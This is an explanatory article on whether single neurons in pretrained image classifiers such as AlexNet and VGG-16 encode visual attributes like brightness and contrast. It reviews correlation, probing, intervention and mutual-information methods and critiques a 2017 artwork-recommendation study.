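# Do individual neurons in pretrained image networks encode visual attributes such as brightness?

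## Neurons, visual attributes and what "encoding" means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Since 2012 most classifiers have been neural networks, which pass the photograph through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list contains a score for every category.

The lists of numbers in the middle of the network can also be used to compare pictures, because pictures that look alike tend to have similar lists. An online gallery can take a network that someone else trained on photographs, run its paintings through it, and recommend those whose lists are closest to those of a customer's earlier purchases. Each number is the output of one artificial neuron, but the numbers have no labels, because training, rather than a designer, determined what each neuron responds to. Researchers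 have therefore looked for neurons whose output follows a property people have a word for. In *Comparing Neural and Attractiveness-based Visual Features for Artwork Recommendation*, Dominguez, Messina and colleagues (2017) found a neuron whose value had a correlation of 0.58 with the brightness of paintings, and wrote that certain neurons "might be partially encoding" such features. How significant this finding is depends on the definitions of "brightness" and "encoding", which both have several meanings in this literature.

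### From pixels to an embedding

That study used AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). AlexNet has 60 million adjustable weights and five convolutional layers, followed by a few fully connected ones.

A colour picture enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In a convolution, a small window slides across the grids. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the window by a fixed set of weights (a filter), adds up the products, and adds a constant. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide and 11 high, so each has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. One filter's results at all positions form a channel. Researchers usually treat a whole channel as one neuron, or unit, even though it has a value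 at every position. To compare a channel with a property of the whole picture, they must first reduce that grid to one number, such as its maximum or average. These can differ greatly, because a single lamp in a dark room can raise a channel's maximum a lot while barely raising its average.

The next step is usually a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written f(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative sum with zero. If a neuron's sum is positive only for fairly bright pictures, its value after the ReLU is zero for every darker picture, so it no longer distinguishes a dim picture from a black one.

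The first layer of a network may not pass on brightness. For example, a filter over four grey pixels in a row outputs their average if its weights are ¼, ¼, ¼ and ¼. If the weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1, it measures differences between neighbouring pixels. Because these weights sum to zero, adding 50 to every pixel leaves the output unchanged, though halving every pixel halves it. Edge detectors also have weights that sum to zero, and Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that the early layers of trained networks closely resemble the edge detectors that engineers design by hand.

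A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value. In AlexNet it grows from 11 pixels wide in the first layer to 51 in the second and 163 in the fifth, because each layer combines neighbouring outputs of the one before. Each of the 4,096 neurons in the first fully connected layer, fc6, depends on the whole image because it takes a weighted sum of all 9,216 values from the convolutional layers. Together, the 4,096 values are the image's embedding. *Content-Based Artwork Recommendation*, by Messina, Dominguez and colleagues, compares paintings by the cosine similarity of their fc6 embeddings, which is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It uses fc6 rather than the next layer, fc7, because earlier work had found that fc6 transferred better to new tasks.

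The same question applies to AlexNet's successors. A vision transformer splits a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes the vectors through attention. OpenAI's CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Meta's DINO is trained without labels to give different crops of the same picture similar embeddings. All of them still produce a list of scalars for each picture, but the answer may not be the same as for AlexNet. DINO's training, for example, randomly changes the colour and brightness of the crops while still rewarding similar embeddings, which favours discarding brightness.

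### Measuring the attributes

Most of the formulas in the paintings research come from *Ranking and Classifying Attractiveness of Photos in Folksonomies* (San Pedro and Siersdorfer, 2009), a paper on predicting which Flickr photographs people would mark as favourites. Messina and colleagues added entropy and local binary patterns. In the table, N is the number of pixels, Y a pixel's luminance, and R, G and B its red, green and blue values.

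| Attribute | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Ȳ = (1/N) Σ Y | average luminance |
| Saturation | (1/N) Σ S, with S = max(R, G, B) − min(R, G, B) | vividness of the colours |
| Contrast | √[(1/N) Σ (Y − Ȳ)²] | spread of luminance around its average |
| Colourfulness | √(σ²rg + σ²yb) + 0.3 √(μ²rg + μ²yb), with rg = R − G and yb = ½(R + G) − B | spread (σ) and average (μ) of the red–green and yellow–blue differences |
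| Sharpness | (1/N) Σ (∂²Y/∂x² + ∂²Y/∂y²) / m | abrupt changes of luminance, relative to the local average m |
| Entropy | −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g) | how evenly the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels g |
| Naturalness | Σ w exp[−½((s − t)/d)²] over skin, grass and sky pixels | how close each group's average saturation s comes to a reference value t, weighted by its share w of the pixels (d is a fixed width) |
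| Texture | 59 counts of local binary patterns | how often each small light–dark pattern occurs |

A picture of four grey pixels with luminances 50, 100, 150 and 200 has a brightness of 125, the average luminance. The deviations from that average are −75, −25, 25 and 75, and the square root of their mean square, about 55.9, is the contrast. A picture with luminances 120, 120, 130 and 130 has the same brightness but a contrast of only 5, so the two attributes are different quantities. In real collections, however, they tend to vary together. Halving every luminance in the first picture, roughly as a shorter exposure would, lowers its brightness to 62.5 and its contrast to about 28. Among photographs that differ mainly in exposure, a neuron that responds only to contrast will therefore look like a brightness neuron.

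Published formulas for contrast differ, so values from different papers may not be comparable. San Pedro and Siersdorfer give the sum of squared deviations without the square root, which makes it a variance. Messina and colleagues omit both the square root and the square. Their formula gives zero for every image because deviations from an average cancel, so it is presumably a misprint.

The saturation formula in the table has a similar problem, because a picture loses saturation merely by getting darker. The formula uses subtraction, which gives a dark red pixel (40, 0, 0) a value of 40 out of a possible 255. The usual HSV formula divides by the pixel's largest channel value and gives the same pixel full saturation. Naturalness is an even cruder measure because it sorts pixels by hue alone, with 25 to 70 degrees for skin, 95 to 135 for grass and 185 to 260 for sky. It therefore classifies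 every pixel of a flat blue abstract canvas as sky.

Texture is harder to capture in a single number. Messina and colleagues use entropy, but entropy depends only on how many pixels have each grey level. The 50-to-200 picture has an entropy of 2 bits however its pixels are shuffled, and a chessboard has the same entropy as a picture that is black on the left and white on the right. Local binary patterns do depend on arrangement. For each pixel, the method compares the eight neighbours with the centre, writes 1 for each brighter neighbour and 0 for each darker one, and counts the resulting patterns, with the irregular ones in a single bin. Adding a constant to every pixel changes none of the comparisons. The result is a histogram of 59 counts, but a neuron has only one value, so researchers must either relate the neuron to one count at a time or use named texture classes such as "striped"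 or "woven", which people assign to pictures and which turn the question into a yes or no.

The word "brightness" covers more than one quantity. One is Y, a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values, 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B, with weights that the International Telecommunication Union set for television (ITU, 2011). Y is about 150 out of 255 for a pure green pixel and about 29 for a pure blue one. Engineers often call this sum luminance, but Charles Poynton objects in his technical note *YUV and luminance harmful* that it is not the physical quantity of that name. Image files store red, green and blue after a non-linear compression, and a weighted sum of compressed values does not measure light.

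Neither quantity directly measures what a viewer experiences. The international standards body for light and colour defines brightness, in CIE's *brightness* (2020), as how much light an area *appears* to give off. Two grey patches with identical pixels can look quite different against dark and light surroundings. The average Ȳ doesn't account for surroundings, so even a neuron that matched Ȳ perfectly might not track how bright a painting looks. The colourfulness measure is closer to perception, because Hasler and Süsstrunk (2003), in *Measuring Colourfulness in Natural Images*, asked people to rate pictures in seven categories and fitted their formula to the ratings, with a correlation above 90%.

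### Four things "encodes brightness" can mean

Scientists do not use words like "represent" very precisely. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, describing brain recordings and asking whether the activity "represented" the stimulus. The scientists on average neither agreed nor disagreed, and were more comfortable saying that the activity "responded to" the stimulus. Evidence that the brain area had a function in a larger network made no detectable difference to their use of "represent".

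In the weakest sense, an artificial neuron encodes brightness if its value correlates with brightness. To test this, researchers run a set of pictures through the network, compute Ȳ for each, and take the Pearson correlation between the neuron's value and Ȳ. This is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. Because the researchers change neither the network nor the pictures, the test cannot separate brightness from whatever accompanies it. For example, a neuron that responds to snow, sky or white studio backgrounds, which are all bright, will correlate with brightness if the collection has enough of them.

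A stronger claim is that the neuron is selective, meaning that it responds to brightness and little else. To test this, researchers can change only the brightness of a picture, then change its other properties while keeping brightness constant. Looking at the pictures that activate the neuron most is a poor substitute, because even if they are all bright, other bright pictures may leave the neuron inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a toy example. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pet" neuron is active only for the first three. Checking only those three makes "animal" seem a perfect label, although the neuron is inactive for the other three animals. Checking only the dog pictures makes "dog" seem perfect too, although the neuron is also active for the cat. A score that counts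 both errors divides the number of pictures that have the property *and* activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

"Encoding" can also mean that an observer could predict the brightness of new pictures from the neuron's value. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple and usually linear model trained to predict an attribute from neuron values while the network itself stays fixed. For one neuron with value a, the prediction is wa + b; for a whole fc6 embedding, it is a weighted sum of 4,096 values plus a constant. The probe must be scored on different pictures from those used to fit its weights. The paintings dataset has 3,490 pictures, fewer than the weights in a full-embedding probe, so such a probe could fit almost any target on its training pictures, even random noise. If a researcher picks the best of 4,096 single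 neurons, that neuron must also be tested on pictures that weren't used to choose it. Success with the full embedding shows that the layer as a whole encodes brightness in this sense, but no single neuron in it has to follow brightness closely.

Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero could match brightness exactly and have no effect on any output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes this argument formally, with a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2021 study of language models by Elazar and colleagues, which found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

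Showing that the network *uses* the neuron for brightness requires intervening on the neuron. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates methods of association, which would include correlation and probing, from methods of intervention. In ablation, the simplest intervention, researchers set the neuron's output to zero, run the pictures again, and measure what the network loses. Ablation removes everything the neuron carried, so a loss need not concern brightness. Other neurons may also carry the same information, in which case the network could lose nothing even if it had been using the neuron. Elazar and colleagues removed directions (weighted combinations of neurons) instead of single neurons. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random to see how much damage any removal would do.

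Some philosophers would reserve "represents" for parts that pass several of these tests. Freiesleben requires the part to be active when the concept is present, and requires that removing or altering the part change the concept's role in the prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the part must be capable of misrepresenting. To test a neuron for brightness, one would copy its value from a bright picture into the network while it processes a dark one, and see whether the output shifts towards the answer for a bright picture. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses the same criteria and cautions that the parts carrying such content are generally not individual neurons. They may be directions, or features that a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network) extracts from an embedding.

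Use is also harder to test for attributes like brightness. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a study of language models, requires researchers to measure an intervention's effect on a task that a model can solve *only* with the property in question. Verb agreement is such a task for grammatical number, because a verb must agree with its subject. Object classification has no obvious equivalent for brightness, since a cat is still a cat in dim light. The gallery's recommender has a different output from the classifier, the similarity between two fc6 embeddings, which does not depend on AlexNet's later layers. Silencing a neuron might reorder the recommendations without changing any class score, or the reverse. Anyone who says that the network uses a neuron for brightness therefore has to specify which output they mean.

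## Correlating single neurons with brightness: the study of paintings

The brightness result comes from a study of art recommendation by Dominguez and colleagues. UGallery, an online store for original work by emerging artists, gave them the records of 1,371 customers, 2,846 purchases and 3,490 works, with an image of each work. They tested whether AlexNet embeddings or simple visual formulas better predicted what a customer would buy next. The embeddings predicted better, but the store could not use them to explain a recommendation to a customer. The group therefore added a short analysis to check whether any single neuron correlated with a property that customers would recognise.

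For every image, they computed the fc6 embedding and seven attributes, leaving out local binary patterns. They then correlated each neuron with each attribute across the collection, giving 4,096 × 7 = 28,672 correlations. The table shows the highest and lowest correlations for each attribute, with the neuron's position in the embedding in brackets. The last column is the square of the stronger of the two.

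| Attribute | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +0.58 (598) | −0.50 (3916) | 34% |
| Saturation | +0.36 (445) | −0.50 (2370) | 25% |
| Sharpness | +0.47 (4095) | −0.37 (1025) | 22% |
| Entropy | +0.34 (286) | −0.44 (3499) | 19% |
| Contrast | +0.39 (469) | −0.28 (3761) | 16% |
| Colourfulness | +0.30 (1014) | −0.34 (2410) | 11% |
| Naturalness | +0.085 (2626) | −0.026 (2499) | 0.7% |

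A negative correlation is as informative as a positive one. Neuron 3916 tends to be more active for dark pictures, and neuron 2370 for greyish ones.

The published numbers don't show that each of the fourteen different neurons in the table specialises in its attribute. They include only the extremes, so we know only the limits of neuron 598's other correlations. Its correlation with contrast cannot be above 0.39, but its correlation with saturation could be almost −0.50. It would then detect greyness nearly as well as brightness.

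### How strong a correlation of 0.58 is

The share of variance in the table is the fraction of an attribute's variation that a straight-line prediction from the neuron explains. For neuron 598 and brightness it is 0.5815² ≈ 0.34, which leaves about two thirds unexplained, so the neuron predicts brightness imprecisely. If the brightness of the pictures has a standard deviation of 50 levels, for example, guessing the average every time gives a typical error of 50, and predicting from neuron 598 reduces it only to 50 × √(1 − 0.34) ≈ 41.

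The unexplained part may come from a threshold in the neuron's response rather than from noise. The values of neuron 598 run from 0 to 49.66, consistent with an output taken after the ReLU, so the neuron is probably at zero for many pictures. If brightness is normally distributed, a neuron that stays at zero up to average brightness and rises linearly above it has a correlation of 0.86 with brightness. If the threshold is one standard deviation higher, so that the neuron responds only to the brightest 16% of pictures, the correlation is 0.61, close to the published figure.

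A neuron that responds over the whole brightness range but very noisily could have the same correlation, but the neuron with the threshold would be far more precise for bright pictures. A scatter plot of the neuron's value against brightness would show which kind neuron 598 is. Dominguez and colleagues instead published a curve of all 4,096 brightness correlations, sorted by size, and a few example pictures. They also do not state which correlation coefficient they used. If it was a rank correlation, its square is not a share of variance.

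### Whether chance could produce it

The paper describes several of the correlations as "significant" but names no test. With this many pictures, even a very weak correlation can be significant. If a neuron has nothing to do with brightness, and the pictures are independent of each other, its correlation over n pictures varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which here is 1/√3,489 ≈ 0.017. A correlation of only 0.033 is then significant at the usual 5% level, and about 205 of 4,096 neurons unrelated to brightness would reach that level by chance.

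Neuron 598 was chosen by searching for the best neuron, so it is fairer to compare it with the best of 4,096 useless neurons. The largest of 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless neuron would reach about 3.6 × 0.017 ≈ 0.06.

In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) considered p variables that are independent of each other and unrelated to the outcome. They proved that, in large samples, √n times the largest absolute correlation behaves like the largest absolute value among p standard normal draws. They suggest that a correlation is hard to call genuine unless it exceeds the 90th or 95th percentile of this chance maximum. For the paintings, the 95th percentile is about 0.074, or 0.081 if the search covers all seven attributes.

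The best brightness correlation is 34 standard deviations from zero, so chance alone is not a serious explanation for it. Chance correlations are small here because the study uses so many pictures. One of Fan and colleagues' examples has 47,292 gene measurements from only 90 people, and with so few people, the best of the unrelated measurements would have a correlation of about 0.4 by chance.

The pictures are not independent. Messina and colleagues, who worked with the same 3,490 items, report that they come from 423 artists, with about eight works each. Eight dark seascapes by one artist carry less information than eight unrelated pictures. If each artist counts as only one picture, which is a pessimistic assumption, the standard deviation rises to 1/√422 ≈ 0.049 and the largest correlation expected by chance among the neurons reaches about 0.18. Brightness and the next five attributes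 in the table are still far above that, but naturalness is not.

The normal approximation can also be misleading when a neuron is zero for most pictures. Zeros don't change the standard deviation of a chance correlation, but they can make extreme values much more common. If a neuron is active for exactly one picture, its correlation with an attribute equals that picture's distance from the average, in standard deviations, divided by √3,489 ≈ 59. A picture 10 standard deviations sharper than average would therefore give the neuron a correlation with sharpness of 10/59 ≈ 0.17. Under the normal approximation, 0.17 is ten standard deviations from zero and should practically never occur.

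A permutation test avoids the problem. It keeps the embeddings fixed, shuffles the brightness values among the pictures, recomputes all 4,096 correlations and records the largest. After a thousand shuffles, one counts how often the largest shuffled correlation was at least as large as the real one. The shuffled data have the same zeros and outliers as the real data. The neurons also remain correlated with each other, which matters because the largest correlation expected by chance depends on those correlations. Fan and colleagues use a different resampling method for that reason, although the dependence did not look very strong in their simulations. For the paintings, the shuffle should also keep each artist's works together.

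The paper does not report such a test. The test would probably not overturn the brightness result, because average luminance must lie between 0 and 255, so no picture can be an extreme outlier. Sharpness has no natural upper limit, so the test matters more for its correlation of 0.47.

### The odd row for naturalness

Dominguez and colleagues report the extreme correlations for naturalness as 0.0852 and −0.0256 in their table, but as .008 and −.002 in the text, about ten times smaller. The values in the text are very unlikely to be right. They would put all 4,096 correlations between −0.002 and 0.008, when even a column of random numbers would produce correlations from about −0.06 to 0.06. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

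Even the table's values for naturalness are strange. The highest correlation, 0.085, is slightly above what chance would give for independent pictures, but the lowest is much closer to zero than expected by chance. These values would make sense if nearly all the pictures had the same naturalness score and a few had a much higher one. A neuron that is inactive for those few is only a little below its average, since its activation cannot go below zero, so its correlation is only slightly negative. A neuron that is strongly active for them can be many standard deviations above its average, so its correlation can be further from zero.

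A unit error could have produced such scores. The naturalness formula is meant for saturation values between 0 and 1, but OpenCV, the software library the group used, stores saturation between 0 and 255 for ordinary image files. Without rescaling, the formula gives almost zero for every picture that isn't nearly grey. This is a guess, and only the original code could confirm it or rule it out.

The guess matters because the paper uses naturalness as its contrast case. The group infer from the low correlations that no single neuron seems to encode naturalness explicitly. If the scores were nearly constant, we can learn nothing about the network from those correlations. Even with correct scores, there is no obvious reason for a network to have a neuron for a mixture of skin, grass and sky colours.

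### What else neuron 598 could be following

Chance is easier to rule out than confounding, where a neuron responds to something that merely accompanies brightness. The collection has many possible confounders. The study calls the works paintings, but according to Messina and colleagues, the store's categories also include photography, charcoal and pencil drawing, ceramics and sculpture. A pencil drawing on white paper is bright, almost grey and low in entropy, and so is a white pot photographed against a white wall. Many ImageNet photographs also show one object on a white background, as in a catalogue, so AlexNet could well have learned a neuron that detects plain pale backgrounds.

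A partial correlation can test one suspect at a time. It is the correlation that remains between two quantities once one has subtracted from each whatever a straight line could predict from a third. Call the neuron N, brightness B and the share of the picture that is pale background P. Then

r(NB given P) = [r(NB) − r(NP) × r(BP)] / √[(1 − r(NP)²) × (1 − r(BP)²)].

The numbers here are invented, except for r(NB) = 0.58, which comes from the study. If pale background has a correlation of 0.70 with brightness and 0.75 with the neuron, the numerator is 0.58 − 0.525 = 0.055 and the denominator is √(0.4375 × 0.51) ≈ 0.47. The partial correlation is then about 0.12, so nearly all of the apparent link to brightness disappears. If the neuron's correlation with pale background is only 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.46, and most of the link remains. The published 0.58 is compatible with either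 case.

A low partial correlation would show only that the neuron ignores differences in brightness among pictures with equally large pale backgrounds. This is a narrower claim than that it ignores brightness, because a large pale background is part of what makes a picture bright on average, so removing its effect removes some of the brightness too. The method also works only for confounders that somebody has measured. UGallery's curators recorded the medium of every work and a colour label for 97% of them, but the subject for only 17%. The group could therefore have checked whether the correlation holds within oil paintings alone, but could not have done the same for landscapes.

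Image resolution may confound the result for sharpness. For a later experiment, reported in *The Effect of Explanations and Algorithmic Accuracy on Visual Recommender Systems*, Dominguez, Messina and colleagues (2019) computed the attributes on the store's original image files but shrank every image to 227 × 227 pixels for AlexNet. If they did the same in 2017, the sharpness formula used fine detail that the network never received. Shrinking a picture hardly changes its average brightness but does change its sharpness, because neighboring pixels differ less in a larger file of the same painting. The correlation of 0.47 may therefore partly reflect which kinds of work the store photographed at high resolution.

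In a shop's inventory, colour, subject, medium and lighting all vary together. Other studies have avoided such confounds by controlling their images. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) gave networks the same image at eleven levels of contrast and recorded every channel in the first five convolutional layers. Because the subject stays the same, it cannot explain any change in a neuron's response. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) looked for selective neurons in CLIP using 500 synthetic pictures, each containing one to five simple objects with random shapes and colours, so red objects are no more likely to be circles than squares.

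### One layer, one network, one store

Dominguez and colleagues chose neuron 598 and scored it on the same pictures, which inflates its correlation slightly. For a true correlation of 0.58, the sampling error over n independent pictures is about (1 − 0.58²)/√n, or 0.011 here. Even if all 4,096 neurons were equally good, the highest measured correlation would exceed the true one by only about 0.04. Dependence between works by the same artist would make the error larger, so a proper test would choose the neuron using some artists' works and score it on other artists' works.

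Testing the neuron on held-back pictures from the same store would not show how it behaves on other kinds of images. A neuron that responds to pale backgrounds could easily pass that test, because the test pictures would have the same mixture of drawings and dark oils. On holiday photographs, where bright pictures contain sky, sand and snow, its correlation with brightness might be very different. The researchers warn that their analysis is only exploratory and that readers should be careful about generalising from it.

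The choice of layer also limits the result, because fc6 is the sixth of AlexNet's eight layers. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled the neurons of ResNet50, a newer convolutional network, and of several vision transformers. Colour labels were most important in ResNet50's early layers, textures and materials in the middle, and objects towards the end, and the transformers followed much the same order. If AlexNet is similar, the study of paintings looked for brightness in a part of the network where simple visual properties are less likely to have their own neurons. A moderate correlation there is more surprising than it would be in the first layer, but it is weak evidence of how closely the best neuron anywhere in AlexNet follows brightness.

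The group also ran VGG16, a deeper network from 2014, but only to recommend works. They left it out of the paper because its recommendations were not significantly different in quality from AlexNet's. This similarity doesn't show whether VGG16 also has a brightness neuron, because two embeddings can rank pictures in almost the same order while spreading the information over their neurons very differently. For example, rotating all of a network's embeddings together preserves every cosine similarity but makes each new coordinate a mixture of the old neurons, so there may no longer be one that follows brightness.

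### Later work

Neither this group nor anyone else appears to have published a replication of the correlation table. In 2017 the group planned to use the relations they had found to explain recommendations to customers, and to test the explanations in a user study. The user studies they ran did not include neuron 598. In their journal article on the same collection, Messina and colleagues added VGG to the recommender, but they did not examine single neurons again, and they described neural networks as "mostly black boxes".

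In the 2019 experiment, Dominguez and colleagues showed some participants a bar chart of brightness, saturation and the other attributes, but only for recommendations from the formulas. For recommendations from AlexNet they showed similar pictures instead, because they said the 4,096 values included no human-interpretable features to chart. *Algorithmic and HCI aspects for explaining recommendations of artistic images* (Dominguez, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 2020) still called the network's features "unexplainable". The paper gives no reason for dropping the earlier idea, but a brightness bar based on a neuron that accounts for a third of the variation in brightness would not have been very accurate.

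In *CuratorNet*, Messina, Cartagena and colleagues (2020) built a new recommender on a larger set of 6,040 works from an online art store. As future work, they suggested explaining its recommendations with Network Dissection, which labels neurons by the objects and textures they respond to. For copyright reasons, they released embeddings instead of the pictures, so nobody can compute a work's brightness from the release alone. The embeddings also come from ResNet50, which produces 2,048 values per picture and has no counterpart to AlexNet's neuron 598.

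Even with the pictures, finding the same neuron would require the same trained copy of AlexNet. Training starts from random weights, so neuron 598 in one copy doesn't correspond to neuron 598 in another. The 2017 paper names the training software and the image set but not the file of weights. But anyone with a public collection of paintings and any trained AlexNet could easily repeat the search by computing the 4,096 correlations and checking whether some neuron in fc6 again reaches about 0.58.

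## Measuring brightness and contrast information through the layers

The correlations for the paintings cover one layer of AlexNet and measure only linear relationships. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) compared all the layers of a network using mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about an attribute, whether or not the relationship is linear. They found that neurons in deeper layers carry less information about brightness on average, and that training causes much of this loss.

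### Uncertainty in bits

Uncertainty here means entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, the formula used earlier for the spread of pixels over grey levels, except that p is now the share of pictures at each level of an attribute. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of very dark, dark, light and very light pictures. The uncertainty about a picture's level is then 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify the level. If a neuron is active only for the very dark and very light pictures, its value always rules out two of the four levels and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is the difference, 1 bit. The correlation is zero, because the neuron is active as often for dark pictures as for light ones.

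For an attribute X and a neuron's value Y, the general formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where p(x, y) is the share of pictures with attribute level x and neuron value y. In the example, four combinations occur, each in a quarter of the pictures. If the neuron had nothing to do with brightness, each would occur in only ¼ × ½ = ⅛ of them. The ratio is therefore 2 for every combination, its logarithm is 1, and the weighted sum is 1 bit. For an unrelated neuron every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero.

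Muratore and colleagues then divide this information by the attribute's entropy, which gives the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the neuron removes. One bit is 50% of the entropy of an attribute with four equally common levels, but only 23% for one with twenty. Without the division, an attribute with more varied values could seem better encoded just because its entropy is higher.

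Mutual information is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a neuron becomes more or less active as pictures get brighter. It is also no better than correlation at excluding confounders.

### Bins and small samples

Brightness and neuron values are continuous, so researchers usually sort both into bins before counting combinations. Muratore and colleagues used 20 bins of equal width for each. The entropy of the attribute is then at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, reached only if all the bins are equally full. Equal-width bins are sensitive to outliers. If one picture drives a neuron to twenty times its usual value, nearly all the other pictures fall into the lowest bins, and the neuron seems to carry almost no information.

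Bins with equal numbers of pictures avoid this. The VGG-16 study modeled its analysis on *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2017), in which Tafazoli and colleagues sorted each rat neuron's responses into three such bins. However, a neuron with only three possible values can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information.

Using more bins creates a different problem. With few pictures per combination, some combinations will be more common than expected purely by chance, and the formula counts these accidents as information. In some cases the resulting bias is as large as the quantity one wants to measure, as Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009) warn in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP*. A study of hearing, *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical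 hierarchy*, gives a standard approximation for it:

bias ≈ [Σ (Rₛ − 1) − (R − 1)] / (2N ln 2).

Here, N is the number of pictures, R is the number of bins that the neuron's values occupy overall, and Rₛ is the number they occupy at brightness level s. If all 20 bins occur at all 20 levels, the numerator is 20 × 19 − 19 = 361. With 1,500 pictures, the bias is 361/2,079 ≈ 0.17 bits, so a neuron that carries no information about brightness would appear to remove about 4% of the uncertainty. The true bias is smaller if many combinations of bin and level never occur. Muratore and colleagues subtracted the bias using the Panzeri–Treves method, which estimates how many bins could occur instead of counting the occupied ones.

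### Layer by layer through VGG-16

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Muratore and colleagues ran 1,500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set through a trained copy of the network and copies with random weights, and recorded 250 randomly chosen units per layer. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit so they could compare each unit's value with the patch of the picture it depends on. This patch is 3 pixels wide in the first layer and 196 pixels wide in the last convolutional layer, while the whole picture is 224 pixels wide. They recorded the values before the ReLU, so their results include differences between pictures that the ReLU removes.

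They measured brightness, which they call "luminosity", as the average pixel intensity in the patch. They measured contrast as the average output of a Sobel filter, which computes how steeply intensity changes between neighbouring pixels. This differs from the standard deviation used for the paintings. A patch with many wide black and white stripes has the same standard deviation as one that is half black and half white, but a higher Sobel contrast, because it has more edges. They also measured the orientation of the strongest edge, and the pair of orientations of the two strongest edges, which they call a corner.

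| Attribute | Layer with the most information per unit | Patch width there | Deeper in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | 1st | 3 pixels | falls steadily |
| Contrast | 3rd | 10 pixels | falls sharply, to below the random network |
| Orientation | 5th | 24 pixels | falls sharply, to below the random network |
| Corners | 5th | 24 pixels | falls more slowly, with a plateau in the middle layers |

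Luminosity information is highest in the first layer, but even there the trained network has far less of it than the random one. Information about the object's category instead stays low through the first half of the network, grows in the last convolutional layers and jumps in the fully connected ones. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the network needs contrast to find edges and edges to find corners, and that each attribute becomes useless or even harmful once the next layers have used it.

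The results for corners are the least certain, because the group kept only the 400 pictures with the clearest corners in each unit's patch. If they gave each of the two orientations 20 bins, there were 400 possible pairs of bins for 400 pictures, and the size of the result depends heavily on the bias correction. The comparison with the random network is more reliable, because a similar bias affects both networks.

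### Why training lowers the information

The early loss of luminosity information follows from the arithmetic of a filter. Let L be the average intensity of a patch and dᵢ the difference between pixel i and that average. The filter's output, apart from a constant, is

Σ wᵢ (L + dᵢ) = L Σ wᵢ + Σ wᵢ dᵢ.

Luminosity enters directly only through the first term. With random weights, this term tends to dominate, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and the dᵢ in a 3-pixel patch are therefore small. The term vanishes if the weights sum to zero, as they do in an edge detector. Muratore and colleagues confirmed that the average weight of the first-layer filters is much closer to zero in the trained network than in the random one.

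Luminosity information also declines with depth in the random network, though more gradually. The group attributes this to deeper filters having more weights, which brings the average of their random weights closer to zero. This cannot be the whole reason, because with independent random weights of equal spread, the typical size of both terms of the output grows at the same rate, with the square root of the number of weights. The growing patches probably matter too, because larger patches contain more variation, which makes the second term more important relative to the first.

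To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, the group built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. A hybrid has the same layers and patch sizes as the fully trained network, so any difference between them must come from the weights. When only the first one, two or three layers were trained, units in the later layers carried more luminosity information than those in the fully trained network, and the difference was even larger for contrast. In hybrids with 3 to 11 trained layers, contrast information per unit rose through the random convolutional layers, whereas it fell in the fully trained network.

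This result also shows that the trained layers still contain contrast information. A random layer receives the picture only through the layer before it, so it cannot add information about the picture. If its individual units carry more contrast information than the trained units that feed them, the trained units must have held that information jointly. For example, many trained units might each become slightly more active at high contrast while also responding to much else. Adding up their activity would preserve the shared tendency and average out some of the other responses. Training therefore lowers how much a typical single unit reveals about contrast, but a combination of units may still reveal a lot.

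### Why one neuron can still reach 0.58

The low information in VGG-16's late layers seems to conflict with the neuron in AlexNet's fc6 that has a correlation of 0.58 with the brightness of paintings. To compare the two results, one can convert the correlation into bits. If a neuron's value and brightness jointly follow a normal distribution, their mutual information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²).

For r = 0.5815, this gives −½ log₂(0.662) ≈ 0.30 bits, so even a correlation that looks substantial corresponds to only about 7% of the 4.3-bit maximum for 20 bins. Information about brightness depends on the square of the correlation, so a neuron with a correlation of 0.2 carries only 0.03 bits, and one with 0.1 carries 0.007.

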